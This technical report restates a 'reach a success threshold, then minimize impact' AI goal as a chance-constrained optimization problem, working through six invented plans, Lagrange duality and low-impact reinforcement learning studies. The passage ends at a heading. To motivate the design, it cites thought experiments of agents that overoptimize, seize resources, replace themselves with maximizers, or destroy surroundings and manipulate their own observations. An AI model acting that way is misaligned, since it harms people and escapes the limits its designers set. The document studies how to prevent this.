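# Restating "reach a success threshold, then minimize impact" as a chance-constrained optimization problem

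## The goal, the running example and the basic concepts

An agent with a threshold-then-minimize goal must first make a task succeed with probability at least p. It must then choose, among the ways of doing that, the one with the least side effect on the rest of the world. AI safety researchers have discussed goals of roughly this shape for systems that should do one limited job and then stop. Optimization theory has a standard form that looks almost the same, the chance-constrained problem, which minimizes impact subject to the success probability being at least p. If this problem could replace the two-step goal, several decades of theory about chance constraints would apply.

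The constrained problem can replace the original only if it keeps the original's intent, which is to be reliable enough, give no credit for reliability beyond that, and disturb as little as possible. It would also help a lot if a real-valued utility (one number for each outcome, with the agent choosing the option with the highest average utility) could still describe the result. It is not obvious that both are possible together.

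### Where the goal comes from

Many task goals that look modest give an agent reason to keep working after the task is almost certainly done. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk that its then director, Nate Soares, gave at Google, uses the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia* as its example. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and it maximizes its expected score, which is the probability that the cauldron is full. The score cannot exceed 1, but at 99.9% the broom can still raise its expected score. If it has spare resources, it therefore keeps fetching pails, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim.

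*Mild optimization*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, makes the same point about an AI that has to paint one car pink. It adds that if every plan has a slightly better alternative that takes one more erg of energy, the agent will use up all the energy it can reach. This is the case for capping success. Each further "nine" of certainty, from 0.99 to 0.999 to 0.9999, is a smaller gain than the last, yet an uncapped agent will use whatever resources it takes to get it. Each nine probably takes more resources than the one before, because the agent will already have taken the easiest precautions.

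An obvious fix is to accept any plan whose chance of success is above a threshold, such as the 0.95 that *Mild optimization* considers. An agent that follows this rule is a satisficer, the economist Herbert Simon's term for one that stops at "good enough". The rule no longer requires the drastic plan, but it still permits it, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also clears 0.95. The rule may even permit the agent to replace itself with a maximizer, since that would very likely get the car painted.

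So the agent needs some way to choose among the plans above the threshold. Stuart Armstrong's 2015 post *Defining a limited satisficer* starts from the intuitive picture of a satisficer as an agent that makes the minimum of effort and disturbs the outside world no more than it must, and argues that the usual definitions do not deliver this. A comment under the post suggests putting the candidate solutions in order of effort and side effects. To get the light in a room right, adjusting the curtains comes early in the order and launching a satellite to block the sun comes much later. The commenter then writes the ideal as a formula: minimize n(x), the effort and side effects of solution x, subject to u(x) > u₀, where u measures how good the solution is and u₀ is the threshold. Put the probability of success in place of u and this is, give or take the strictness of the inequality, the constrained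 problem above. (The commenter did not want the agent to solve it in that form, as the attraction of satisficing is that it saves computation.)

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) use no threshold. Their agent maximizes U = u − μR, where u is the utility of the task, R is a penalty for impact and the scaling factor μ sets how much impact matters. They want u to have an upper bound that is not too hard to approach, and they leave R unbounded so that a large gain on the task cannot make up for a large impact. The bound on u works similarly to the cap, but the agent still trades success against impact at a rate set by μ.

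All of these proposals face an objection. *Mild optimization* argues that an agent that minimizes impact will try as hard as possible to do so, down to the twentieth decimal place, and that this much pressure tends to break an impact measure with even a subtle flaw. The objection seems right, but it doesn't help in choosing between the two-step goal and its constrained version. Both minimize impact, so it is a reason to expect less of each. SatisfIA, a research project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research under Jobst Heitzig, goes further and drops the objective function. Its agents are given ranges for certain variables to fall in, and they use the remaining freedom to act in safer ways.

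### Six plans

Impact is hard to define. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI is on with the world in which it was never successfully switched on. They propose comparing millions or billions of variables, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They also want to exclude effects that nobody could have predicted. If an AI's choice of breakfast for one capricious voter swings a very close election, they would not count that as high impact. This report does not settle the definition. It assumes that impact is a number c, known to the agent, which is zero for doing nothing and larger the more a plan changes the world beyond the task. This is a large assumption, and meeting it may be much of the difficulty in practice.

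A plan is one deterministic course of action with a success probability s and an expected impact c. Its outcome can still be uncertain. The running example has six plans, with invented numbers, and a success threshold of p = 0.95. The last column shows each plan's success probability capped at that threshold.

| Plan | Success probability s | Expected impact c | min(s, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
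| A | 0.80 | 4 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.95 | 26 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.97 | 30 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.999 | 200 | 0.95 |

Plan D is the broom's sort of plan. Compared with C it adds 0.029 to the success probability and 170 to the impact.

Suppose first that success has strict priority over impact, so that any gain in success, however small, outranks any change in impact. This is also called lexicographic priority, because a dictionary orders words in the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are equal. An agent with this goal chooses D, which has the highest value in the second column, 0.999. No other plan ties with D, so the agent ignores the third column and would choose D even if its impact were 200 million.

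The threshold-then-minimize goal changes only the first comparison. The agent compares min(s, 0.95) instead of s, and compares impact only when these capped values are equal. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the rule for any number of objectives as capping every quantity except the last at its own threshold, then comparing them in order. In the example, E, C and D all have the capped value 0.95, so the agent chooses E, which has the lowest impact of the three (26), even though C and D are more reliable.

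Below the threshold, though, success still has strict priority over impact. If E and C are removed from the list, the agent chooses D, with an impact of 200, over B, with an impact of 10, because D's success probability is 0.95 and B's is 0.90. Someone who asks for "95% or so" may not want that. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) remark in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that lexicographic objectives suit only settings where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such settings may be less common in practice.

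### Lotteries, utility and the four axioms

So far the agent has had to settle on a single plan. More generally it follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which may be one plan or a random mixture of several. An agent that tosses a fair coin between A and C has a success probability of 0.885 and an expected impact of 17, the averages of the two plans' figures. (With mixtures on offer the agent can meet the threshold at slightly less impact than E.)

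Each policy the agent could follow produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. An outcome specifies whether the task succeeded and how much the world changed. A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. If success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, whatever the impact, then plan B has expected utility 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, and any plan's expected utility equals its success probability s. This is the broom's utility function, and it ranks plan D first.

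One practical reason to express a goal as a utility is that many planning methods assume a goal of this form. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward signal, usually starts from the "reward hypothesis", which holds that a goal comes down to maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. Shakerinava and colleagues add that a utility states the goal separately from the mechanics of the environment, which matters when the environment is complex or unknown, and that it gives a reliable comparison between policies that are not optimal.

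The other reason comes from coherence arguments in decision theory. These hold that an agent whose choices can't be represented as maximizing expected utility can make a series of choices that each look fine to it and still end up with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had. Critics reply that an agent can avoid such losses by refusing any option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Even so, a goal that no expected utility represents needs some extra defence.

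In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms that determine whether an agent's preferences over lotteries have a utility. Shakerinava and colleagues state them as follows, for any lotteries X, Y and Z.

1. Completeness: either X is at least as good as Y, or Y is at least as good as X (or both). A diner who can neither rank two dishes nor call them equally good violates it.
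2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, likes tea at least as much as juice.
3. Independence: mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is preferred. Say a traveller prefers a train ticket to a bus ticket. One raffle gives her an umbrella with probability 0.3 and otherwise the train ticket, and a second raffle is the same with the bus ticket. She should prefer the first raffle, since the umbrella is equally likely in both.
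4. Continuity: if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. For a person who would rather have 100 euros than 40, and 40 than nothing, there is some chance of winning the 100 that she finds exactly as good as 40 for certain.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique up to multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

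Continuity looks like the most technical of the four axioms, and strict priority violates it. Suppose one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. A mixture of this outcome and a good one is then worse than a middling option whenever the bad outcome has positive probability, and better when that probability is zero. No probability makes the two equally good, as continuity requires. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have a kind of expected utility, but its values are lists of numbers in lexicographic order. Shakerinava and colleagues note that constrained problems violate independence as well as continuity. On the face of it, then, turning the two-step goal into a constrained problem takes it no closer to a real-valued utility.

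### Chance constraints

A chance constraint is a requirement that an event happen with at least a stated probability. The idea comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, and its standard early statement is by Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the idea arose when Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds were scheduling the production, storage and distribution of heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey, where demand depended on the weather. They first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game, but the solution treated it as clairvoyant and malevolent, which seemed inappropriate. The company's rule was to supply all demand, but some possible winters would have made that impossible, and the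 company had fallen short several times before. So the modellers wanted to express a rule that holds almost all the time.

In symbols, with x for the decision and b for the random quantities, the constraint is

P( g(x, b) ≥ 0 ) ≥ α,

where g(x, b) ≥ 0 says that the requirement is met, for instance that supply covers demand, and α is a probability that the modeller picks in advance. The decision-maker then optimizes something else, typically an expected cost, over the decisions that satisfy the constraint.

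The oil company tolerated a small chance of failure because it could not be certain of success. An AI agent may be able to get close to certainty, but its designer tolerates some chance of failure because of what the agent would do to get there. The mathematics is the same in both cases. However, a constraint of the form "at least α" was never meant to discourage reliability above α, so any discouragement has to come from the quantity that the agent minimizes.

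The connection with satisficing is also older than the AI discussion. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) distinguish three objectives: maximizing expected value, minimizing variance, and maximizing the probability of reaching a prescribed level. They connect the third with Simon's satisficing. That objective is unsuitable here because an agent that maximizes its chance of reaching a fixed level behaves like the broom. The threshold belongs in the constraint, with expected impact as the objective to minimize.

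For the six plans, the event is the success of the task and α is 0.95. Plans N, A and B fail the constraint, while E, C and D satisfy it, with impacts of 26, 30 and 200. E has the smallest impact of these three, so the constrained problem also selects E.

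## Writing the goal as a chance constraint

The agent picks plan E whether it follows the two-step goal or solves the chance-constrained problem. But agreement on one set of six invented plans is weak evidence that the two always match, and "95% is enough" doesn't specify what the agent should ignore once it reaches 95%. Depending on what that is, the agent picks E or D.

### What to cap

A designer can cap the payoff of each outcome. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the broom a payoff of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by a deadline and 0 otherwise. An overflowing cauldron earns nothing extra, but the broom can still raise its expected payoff by becoming more certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras may have failed or its memory may be wrong. In the running example, success already has a payoff of 1 and failure 0,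 so a cap at 1 changes nothing. A cap at 0.95 doesn't help either, since it makes every plan's expected payoff 0.95 × s, which is still highest for D.

The alternative is to cap the probability instead of the payoff. Capping the payoff u scores a plan by the average of min(u, 1), which still rewards extra certainty. Capping the probability averages u first and then cuts the average off at 0.95, which removes that reward.

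There is also a pass-or-fail rule, which scores a plan 1 if s is at least 0.95 and 0 otherwise. In *only optimize to 95*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, one participant suggests a version in which the agent may act only if the action brings the probability of success to 95% or more. The same participant notes a drawback, that such an agent would not take even a low-impact action to get from 50% to 55%.

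In the table below the agent breaks ties by choosing the lower impact.

| What the agent scores | A | B | E | C | D | Choice from all six plans | Choice from N, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the capped payoff | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.999 | D | B |
| Capped probability, min(s, 0.95) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | E | B |
| Pass or fail | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | E | N |

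### Why the two forms have the same solutions

Let s(π) be the success probability of a policy π, c(π) its expected impact, and p the success threshold. An agent with the two-step goal first keeps the policies with the highest min(s(π), p), then picks one with the lowest c(π). The chance-constrained problem is to minimize c(π) subject to s(π) ≥ p. If at least one available policy reaches p, the two problems have the same solutions.

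1. For every policy, min(s(π), p) is at most p.
2. It equals p exactly when s(π) ≥ p.
3. Some policy reaches p, so the highest capped value is p, and the policies that attain it are exactly those with s(π) ≥ p.
4. The agent then minimizes c(π) over those policies, which is the constrained problem.

The proof also covers policies that choose randomly among plans. It holds even when no best policy exists. If the agent can always find a policy above the threshold with slightly less impact, neither problem has a solution.

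The two-step goal and the constrained problem have the same solutions, but they don't rank all plans the same way. An agent with the two-step goal ranks B above A, because 0.90 is more than 0.80. Both plans violate the constraint, so the constrained problem doesn't rank one above the other. This difference doesn't matter as long as the agent can carry out its best choice.

Both forms may also be more rigid than the designer wanted. Suppose there is also a plan F with a success probability of 0.999 and an impact of 26.1. Either agent would reject F in favour of E, giving up almost five percentage points of reliability to reduce impact by 0.1. This follows from taking "no credit beyond p" literally, but I suspect few people who say "95% is enough" would make that choice.

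### When no plan reaches the threshold

If E, C and D are removed, leaving only N, A and B, the constrained problem has no solution. Mixing plans does not help, because the success probability of a mixture is an average and cannot exceed 0.90. The agent with the two-step goal still chooses B. For all three plans min(s, 0.95) equals s, so the cap has no effect and the agent simply maximizes success.

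If a plan with a success probability of 0.901 and an impact of 5,000 is also available, the agent takes it over B, which has an impact of only 10. The broom's behaviour therefore comes back whenever no plan meets the threshold, and the designer may not know in advance that this will happen. It can also come back when the agent underestimates its good plans' chances of success and wrongly concludes that none of them meets the threshold.

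Methods for solving constrained problems often assume that the constraint can be satisfied. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) give algorithms that learn policies under a chance constraint, and they assume that at least one policy satisfies it with room to spare. A designer who uses the constrained form therefore has to add a fallback for cases where no policy satisfies the constraint, and there are three obvious candidates.

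**Do nothing.** The agent chooses N, as under the pass-or-fail rule. This keeps impact at zero and gives the agent no reason to look for drastic plans. But it rules out fairly good, low-impact options such as A, which has a success probability of 0.80 and an impact of 4. It also assumes that the agent discovers the problem before it starts, because abandoning a half-finished job may do a good deal of damage. With enough requirements, the agent may hardly ever act, because every action scores badly on some objective. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) calls this "decision paralysis".

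**Maximize success.** The two-step goal already does this. It gives the agent the best chance of succeeding at a difficult task, and it seems right when failure is much worse than any side effect the agent could cause. For a powerful agent, it is the most dangerous of the three options, for the reason above.

The agent can stop, tell someone that B would succeed with probability 0.90 at an impact of 10 and A with probability 0.80 at an impact of 4, and wait for a decision. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a design of this sort by Zhang, Durfee and Singh. Their agent first looks for a plan that changes only features of the environment it knows it may change. If it finds none, it asks a human which other features it may alter. In a later version, it stops operating if side effects are unavoidable.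 Saisubramanian and colleagues object that this does not suit settings where people expect the agent to finish the task anyway and keep side effects as low as it can. Reporting and waiting also requires a person who is available and has time to decide.

Reporting seems closest to the original intent. Someone who asks for 95% at minimal impact presumably believes that 95% is achievable, and we can't tell from the request what they would want if it weren't. When nobody is available to ask, doing nothing seems like the better default, as long as the agent can stop safely.

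### Choices inside the formula

Even with a fallback, "minimize impact subject to a success probability of at least 0.95" has several readings.

One serious mistake is to read "expected impact 26" as "impact of about 26." Expected impact is an average, so it can hide a rare disaster. Suppose a plan has no impact in 999 runs out of 1,000 and an impact of 26,000 in the remaining one. Its expected impact is 26, the same as that of a plan that causes exactly 26 every time.

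A designer could instead limit the chance of a large impact, for example by requiring that the impact exceed 100 in at most 1% of runs. The risky plan passes this test too, and would still pass if its rare disaster had an impact of 26 million. As Chow and colleagues note, a limit on the probability of a large cost does not measure how large the cost gets beyond the limit. They also consider conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst fraction of cases. Over the worst 1% of runs, the average impact is 26 for the steady plan and 2,600 for the risky one, because a tenth of the risky plan's worst runs have an impact of 26,000 and the rest have none.

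In their view, a chance constraint is particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot colliding with something. This seems a reason to use one for the task, which either succeeds or doesn't, and to be more careful about using one for impact, which has no natural threshold. The running example uses expected impact because it is easy to calculate for mixtures of plans. If catastrophes are a concern, the problem should also include a limit on the tail of the impact distribution.

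Another choice is whether the threshold applies to the whole task or to each stage. Charnes and colleagues distinguish joint chance constraints, which set a probability that several requirements all hold, from individual ones, which set a probability for each requirement. If a task has ten independent stages that each succeed with probability 0.95, all ten succeed with probability of only about 0.60. To reach 0.95 overall, each stage needs about 0.995. An engineer who applies a whole-task threshold of 95% to each stage will get a much less reliable agent than the user asked for. Applying a per-stage 95% to the whole task makes the agent put in far more effort than it needs to.

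The constraint also depends on when the agent assesses the probability. Suppose an agent has to deliver a parcel, and the road has a one in ten chance of being blocked. The agent always succeeds if the road is open and succeeds half the time if it is blocked. Before setting out, its success probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which meets the threshold. If the requirement applies again once the agent has seen the road, a blocked road leaves a success probability of only 0.5, which falls short. The agent must then find a plan that meets the threshold, perhaps with great impact. Charnes and colleagues also draw this distinction, between total and conditional probability constraints.

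The phrase "95% sure" can also lead readers to confuse the event with the agent's belief about it. A reply in *only optimize to 95* imagines an AI that fills the cauldron and then realizes that later observations will probably move its estimate away from exactly 95%. It therefore destroys everything except the cauldron, shields the cauldron from outside influence and installs a device that destroys it with a probability of slightly under 5%. The original poster answered that the target was "95% or more", which removes the reason for the device. But if the requirement applies to the agent's later belief, the agent might still satisfy it by controlling what it observes. The reply that describes the device also imagines an AI that destroys the user's cauldron and everything around it to get resources for building one that fits the specification slightly better, which is a problem with how the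 event is defined.

For a written specification, then, it is worth checking the following.

1. Which event counts as success, and by when?
2. Does the cap apply to the probability of that event, and does the text say "at least" rather than "exactly"?
3. When does the agent assess the probability, and does the requirement concern the event itself or a later belief about it?
4. Does the threshold cover the whole task or each stage?
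5. Does the agent minimize average impact, limit large impacts, or both, and over what period?
6. What does the agent do if no plan reaches the threshold?

Arbital offers a testable rule that the broom should follow some policy with at least a 95% chance of getting the cauldron nine-tenths full. With the deadline added, the rule handles items 1 and 2 well. It doesn't address impact or include a fallback, and the entry notes that the broom could still flood the workshop, or destroy the world after the deadline. Arbital still considers the rule a properly limited task, because there seems to be no sequence of policies that satisfy it increasingly well with increasing effort.

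A specification that passes all six checks still covers only the top-level goal. *only optimize to 95* quotes a passage from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You* in which Chivers asks Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about the 95% rule. Yudkowsky knew of no predictable failure, but he said the whole AI has to be limited. His example was a system with two internal processes that compete without limit, each of which might consume any amount of resources even if the stated goal is modest.

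### Experiments with slack and thresholds

One way to avoid the infeasible case is to set the threshold a fixed amount, called the slack, below the best the agent can do. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a traveller who must arrive "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". The best plan always meets such a threshold, so the problem is always feasible. With a slack of 0.05 in success probability, the threshold for the six plans is 0.949 and the agent chooses E. If only N, A and B are left, the threshold drops to 0.85 and the agent chooses B.

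The drawback is that making a drastic plan available can raise the impact of the plan the agent follows, even if the agent never uses the drastic one. With D available and a slack of 0.03, the threshold is 0.969, so the agent chooses C, with an impact of 30. Without D, the threshold falls to 0.94, and the agent chooses E, with an impact of 26. A fixed threshold doesn't have this problem.

Saisubramanian and colleagues built agents of this kind, extending their 2020 paper *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*. Each agent puts its task first but may give up a limited amount of expected reward on it to reduce side effects. In one test environment, a 15 × 15 grid, the agent pushes a box to a goal as fast as it can, and pushing it over certain surfaces, such as a rug, brings a penalty of 5 for a mild side effect or 10 for a severe one. In another, a car drives through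 puddles and can avoid splashing pedestrians by going slowly, which reduces its task reward by 2 per move instead of 1. The agents start out unaware of the side effects and learn the penalties from human feedback or by exploring.

To set the slack, the algorithm solves the task once with all actions available and once without the actions that cause side effects. The difference in expected reward is the smallest slack that avoids side effects entirely. If the task is impossible without those actions, the algorithm returns an infinite slack, so infeasibility arises here too. For those problems, the researchers set the slack to 15% of the task's expected cost, because the slack was typically within 15% when side effects were avoidable.

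The method worked reasonably well. When the researchers raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value, the average penalty tended to fall, while the cost of the main task changed very little. An agent that asked about randomly chosen actions reduced its side effects significantly after 500 queries. Another agent, which subtracted a weighted penalty from its reward, did poorly with the same learned model of side effects but much better with a perfect model. The researchers also mention that the agent uses all of its slack even when doing so barely reduces side effects, a weakness that resembles the plan F problem.

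These results are only indirectly relevant to the goal of reaching a success threshold and then minimizing impact. The slack applied to time and cost, not to the probability of success, and the researchers deliberately considered only side effects that were not safety-critical and did not stop the agent from finishing.

Peter Vamplew's group in Australia took a threshold approach. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) gave agents a task reward and a separate impact reward. They derived the impact reward from the state of the environment, so no one had to specify it by hand. They then compared several rules for combining the two rewards. According to Smith and colleagues, the best rule puts the threshold on impact, so the agent first makes sure its impact is acceptable and then maximizes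 task performance.

This swaps the objective and the constraint of the goal here. Its advantage is that it always has a solution if doing nothing counts as acceptable. However, the agent uses its whole impact allowance to gain extra success. With an allowance of 200, it would choose D.

Smith and colleagues tested this agent against four smoother rules of their own in four small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to move a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or take more steps and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. The researchers scored each agent on task reward and impact combined, and multiplied either the task reward or the impact penalties by factors from 0.01 to 100 to see how sensitive the agent was to the change. In the box world, the thresholded agent's average score during training stayed between 9.9 and 10.9 however they scaled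 the task reward. When they divided the impact penalties by ten, its score fell to about −15, as did those of all four smoother agents.

This is probably because strict priority makes the scale of the lower-ranked quantity irrelevant, while a threshold depends on the units of the quantity it applies to. If so, that favours putting the threshold on success, because a probability always runs from 0 to 1 and impact has no natural unit. After training, the thresholded agent and the best of the others differed very little, so the comparison is mostly about how fast the agents learn and how many mistakes they make while learning.

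An agent that learns its estimates faces a further problem, because Vamplew, Foale and colleagues found that noisy estimates interact badly with non-linear rules for choosing actions, such as a threshold. If the agent estimates plan E's success probability at 0.949 instead of 0.95, it switches to C, and if it also puts C slightly below 0.95, it switches to D. These small errors in probability raise the impact from 26 to 200. An agent that overestimates A's success probability as 0.96 will choose A and fail one time in five. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) treats sensitivity to overestimation as one of two general problems with learners of this type.

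Another fault of early thresholded learners was that they ignored reward already received. Vamplew and Foale (2026) argue that the agent needs to base its actions on both the current state and the reward so far, whichever learning algorithm it uses, except in special cases such as tasks where all reward arrives at the end.

Other recent work sets no threshold on success. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proves that its algorithms converge to the best policy under strict priority, but without a cap on success, an agent that ranks success first would learn plan D. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from attainable utility preservation, which penalizes actions that substantially change the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The original method uses a fixed weight for the penalty. The 2026 version adjusts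 the weight while the agent operates and guarantees limits on the rate of violations. This resembles a chance constraint, since the designer no longer has to guess how heavily to weigh side effects against the task.

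## Solving it with a Lagrange multiplier

Most planning methods maximize the average of a single number and don't accept a side condition such as "with probability at least 0.95". A Lagrange multiplier removes the side condition by giving success a weight, λ, in that number. The agent maximizes the average for a given λ, and the designer adjusts λ until the result meets the threshold.

### Replacing the constraint with a price

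Let 1[success] be the broom's score, which is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its expected value is the success probability s, just as c is the expected impact. Most of what follows depends on the fact that, for a random mixture of plans, s and c are the weighted averages of the plans' own values.

The Lagrangian of a policy π is

L(π, λ) = c(π) − λ(s(π) − p), with λ ≥ 0.

The agent makes L as low as it can. It pays λ for each unit by which its success probability falls short of p, and gets λ back for each unit by which it exceeds p. The part λp is the same for every policy, so minimizing L amounts to maximizing λs(π) − c(π), which is the expected value of

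λ · 1[success] − impact.

For a fixed λ, the agent maximizes an ordinary expected utility. With λ = 200, a success with an impact of 12 has utility 188, and a failure with the same impact has utility −12. This agent accepts up to 2 more units of expected impact to raise its probability of success by one percentage point.

To find the right λ, write d(λ) for the lowest value of L that any policy reaches at that price. This number never exceeds the least impact that the constraint allows. Take any policy that meets the constraint. Its s − p is zero or positive, so its L is at most its impact c, and d(λ) is at most its L. Every λ therefore gives a lower bound on the answer, and the dual problem is to find the λ with the highest bound. For the six plans and p = 0.95:

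| Price λ | Plan with the lowest L | Its success probability | Bound d(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | A | 0.80 | 11.5 |
| 200 | B | 0.90 | 20 |
| 285.7 | B and C tie | 0.90 and 0.97 | 24.29 |
| 500 | C | 0.97 | 20 |
| 10,000 | D | 0.999 | −290 |

As λ increases, the bound changes at the rate p − s, so it rises while the chosen plan's success probability is below 0.95 and falls once that probability exceeds 0.95. The bound peaks at λ* = 285.7.

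### Why the best bound is exact

So far, 24.29 is only a lower bound on the minimum expected impact. Suppose the agent follows B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 5/7. Its success probability is 2/7 × 0.90 + 5/7 × 0.97 = 0.95, and its expected impact is 2/7 × 10 + 5/7 × 30 = 24.29. This policy meets the constraint and its expected impact equals the lower bound, so it is optimal.

The general result, called strong duality, holds whenever the agent may randomize between policies and some policy's success probability exceeds the threshold. For the proof, let m(t) be the least expected impact of any policy whose success probability is at least t. Take two thresholds and the lowest-impact policy for each, and let the agent toss a coin to choose between the two policies. The mixture's success probability is at least halfway between the thresholds, and its expected impact is halfway between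 those of the two policies. So m at the midpoint is no higher than the average of m at the two thresholds. The same holds for any other weights, so m is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.

At any interior point, a convex curve has a straight line that touches it there and lies on or below it everywhere else. Let λ* be the slope of that line at p. It is not negative, because asking for more success never lowers the least impact. For every policy,

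c ≥ m(s) ≥ m(p) + λ*(s − p).

Moving the last term to the left gives c − λ*(s − p) ≥ m(p), so with the multiplier λ* every policy has an L of at least m(p), and therefore d(λ*) ≥ m(p). Since d can't exceed m(p), the two are equal. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to control systems with random disturbances, where the policy must keep the system safe throughout a run with a given probability.

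With success probability on the horizontal axis and impact on the vertical axis, the graph of m is the lower boundary of the convex hull of the six plans. It passes through N, A, B, C and D, which are the supported plans, and its slope is 5 from N to A, 60 from A to B, 285.7 from B to C and 5,862 from C to D. Plan E lies 1.71 above this boundary, so no value of the multiplier makes the agent choose it, although E is the best plan for an agent that must choose only one.

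### Room above the threshold

The proof needs a line with a finite slope at p. Such a line exists if some policy's success probability is strictly greater than p, which is called strict feasibility or Slater's condition. Plans C and D satisfy it here. The condition also limits how high λ* can be. Plan C exceeds the threshold by 0.02 at an impact of 30, so d(λ) is at most 30 − 0.02λ, which is negative once λ passes 1,500. Since d(0) is 0, λ* can't be above 1,500.

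If p equals the best success probability available, whether the method works depends on the plans. It still works for the original six with p = 0.999, where λ no longer has an upper limit and any value from 5,862 gives the correct answer, 200.

With infinitely many plans, there may be no valid multiplier. Suppose that for every s from 0 to 1 there is a plan with success probability s and impact 100 × (1 − √(1 − s)). Certain success then has an impact of 100, and the slope of impact in s is 50/√(1 − s), which grows without limit as s approaches 1. If the designer demands p = 1 and sets λ = 1,000, the agent chooses a plan that fails 0.25% of the time, and the lower bound on impact is 97.5. Raising λ brings the agent closer to certain success, but no finite λ makes it choose s = 1.

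Schmid and colleagues sketch a worse case. In the running example, it would mean that plans with impact 30 can reach any success probability below 0.999, only D reaches 0.999, and no plan exceeds it. The least impact for p = 0.999 is then 200. Yet for any λ, some plan with impact 30 has a shortfall so small that the penalty is almost zero, so d(λ) never rises above 30. The gap of 170 remains however large λ gets. If the designer lowers the threshold even slightly, the least impact drops to 30 and the gap disappears. It therefore seems wise to choose a threshold that some known plan beats by a margin.

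When no policy reaches p, the bound d(λ) grows without limit as λ increases. For the six plans with p = 0.9995, d(λ) is 200 + 0.0005λ when λ is large. An automatic search would keep raising λ while the agent kept following plan D. The search therefore needs a maximum λ at which it stops and switches to the designer's chosen fallback.

### The price of certainty

The multiplier also shows how much impact a slightly stricter threshold would add.

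| Threshold p | Best mixture uses | λ* | Extra impact per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.80 | N and A | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | A and B | 60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 to 0.97 | B and C | 285.7 | 2.86 |
| 0.97 to 0.999 | C and D | 5,862 | 58.6 |

At a boundary between two rows, any multiplier between the two rows' values is valid. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.96 adds 2.86 to the minimum impact, while raising it from 0.97 to 0.98 adds 58.6. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023), the multiplier similarly measures how hard the constraint is to satisfy.

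The steep rise near certainty doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Each extra nine of reliability adds only a tenth as much success probability as the one before, so even if every nine took the same additional impact, the additional impact per unit of success probability would rise tenfold each time. It rises faster if later nines take more impact.

A designer can use λ* to check whether a threshold is sensible. At λ* = 285.7, the agent considers failing the task as bad as 285.7 units of impact, more than nine times plan C's total impact. If that seems absurd for painting one car pink, then 0.95 is too strict for the plans available. A 95% threshold sounds mild partly because λ* is left unstated. Raising the threshold to 0.98 raises λ* to 5,862.

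Switching to a multiplier changes the goal by removing the cap at p from the agent's objective, so the agent now gets credit for success above 0.95. With λ fixed at 285.7, it rejects D only because the extra 0.029 of success over C is worth 8.3 units of impact, while D's extra impact is 170. But it would choose plan F, which the two-step goal rejects because its impact is 0.1 higher than E's. Keeping λ fixed can also lead to the wrong choice when the plans' impacts change.

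### Tasks with many steps

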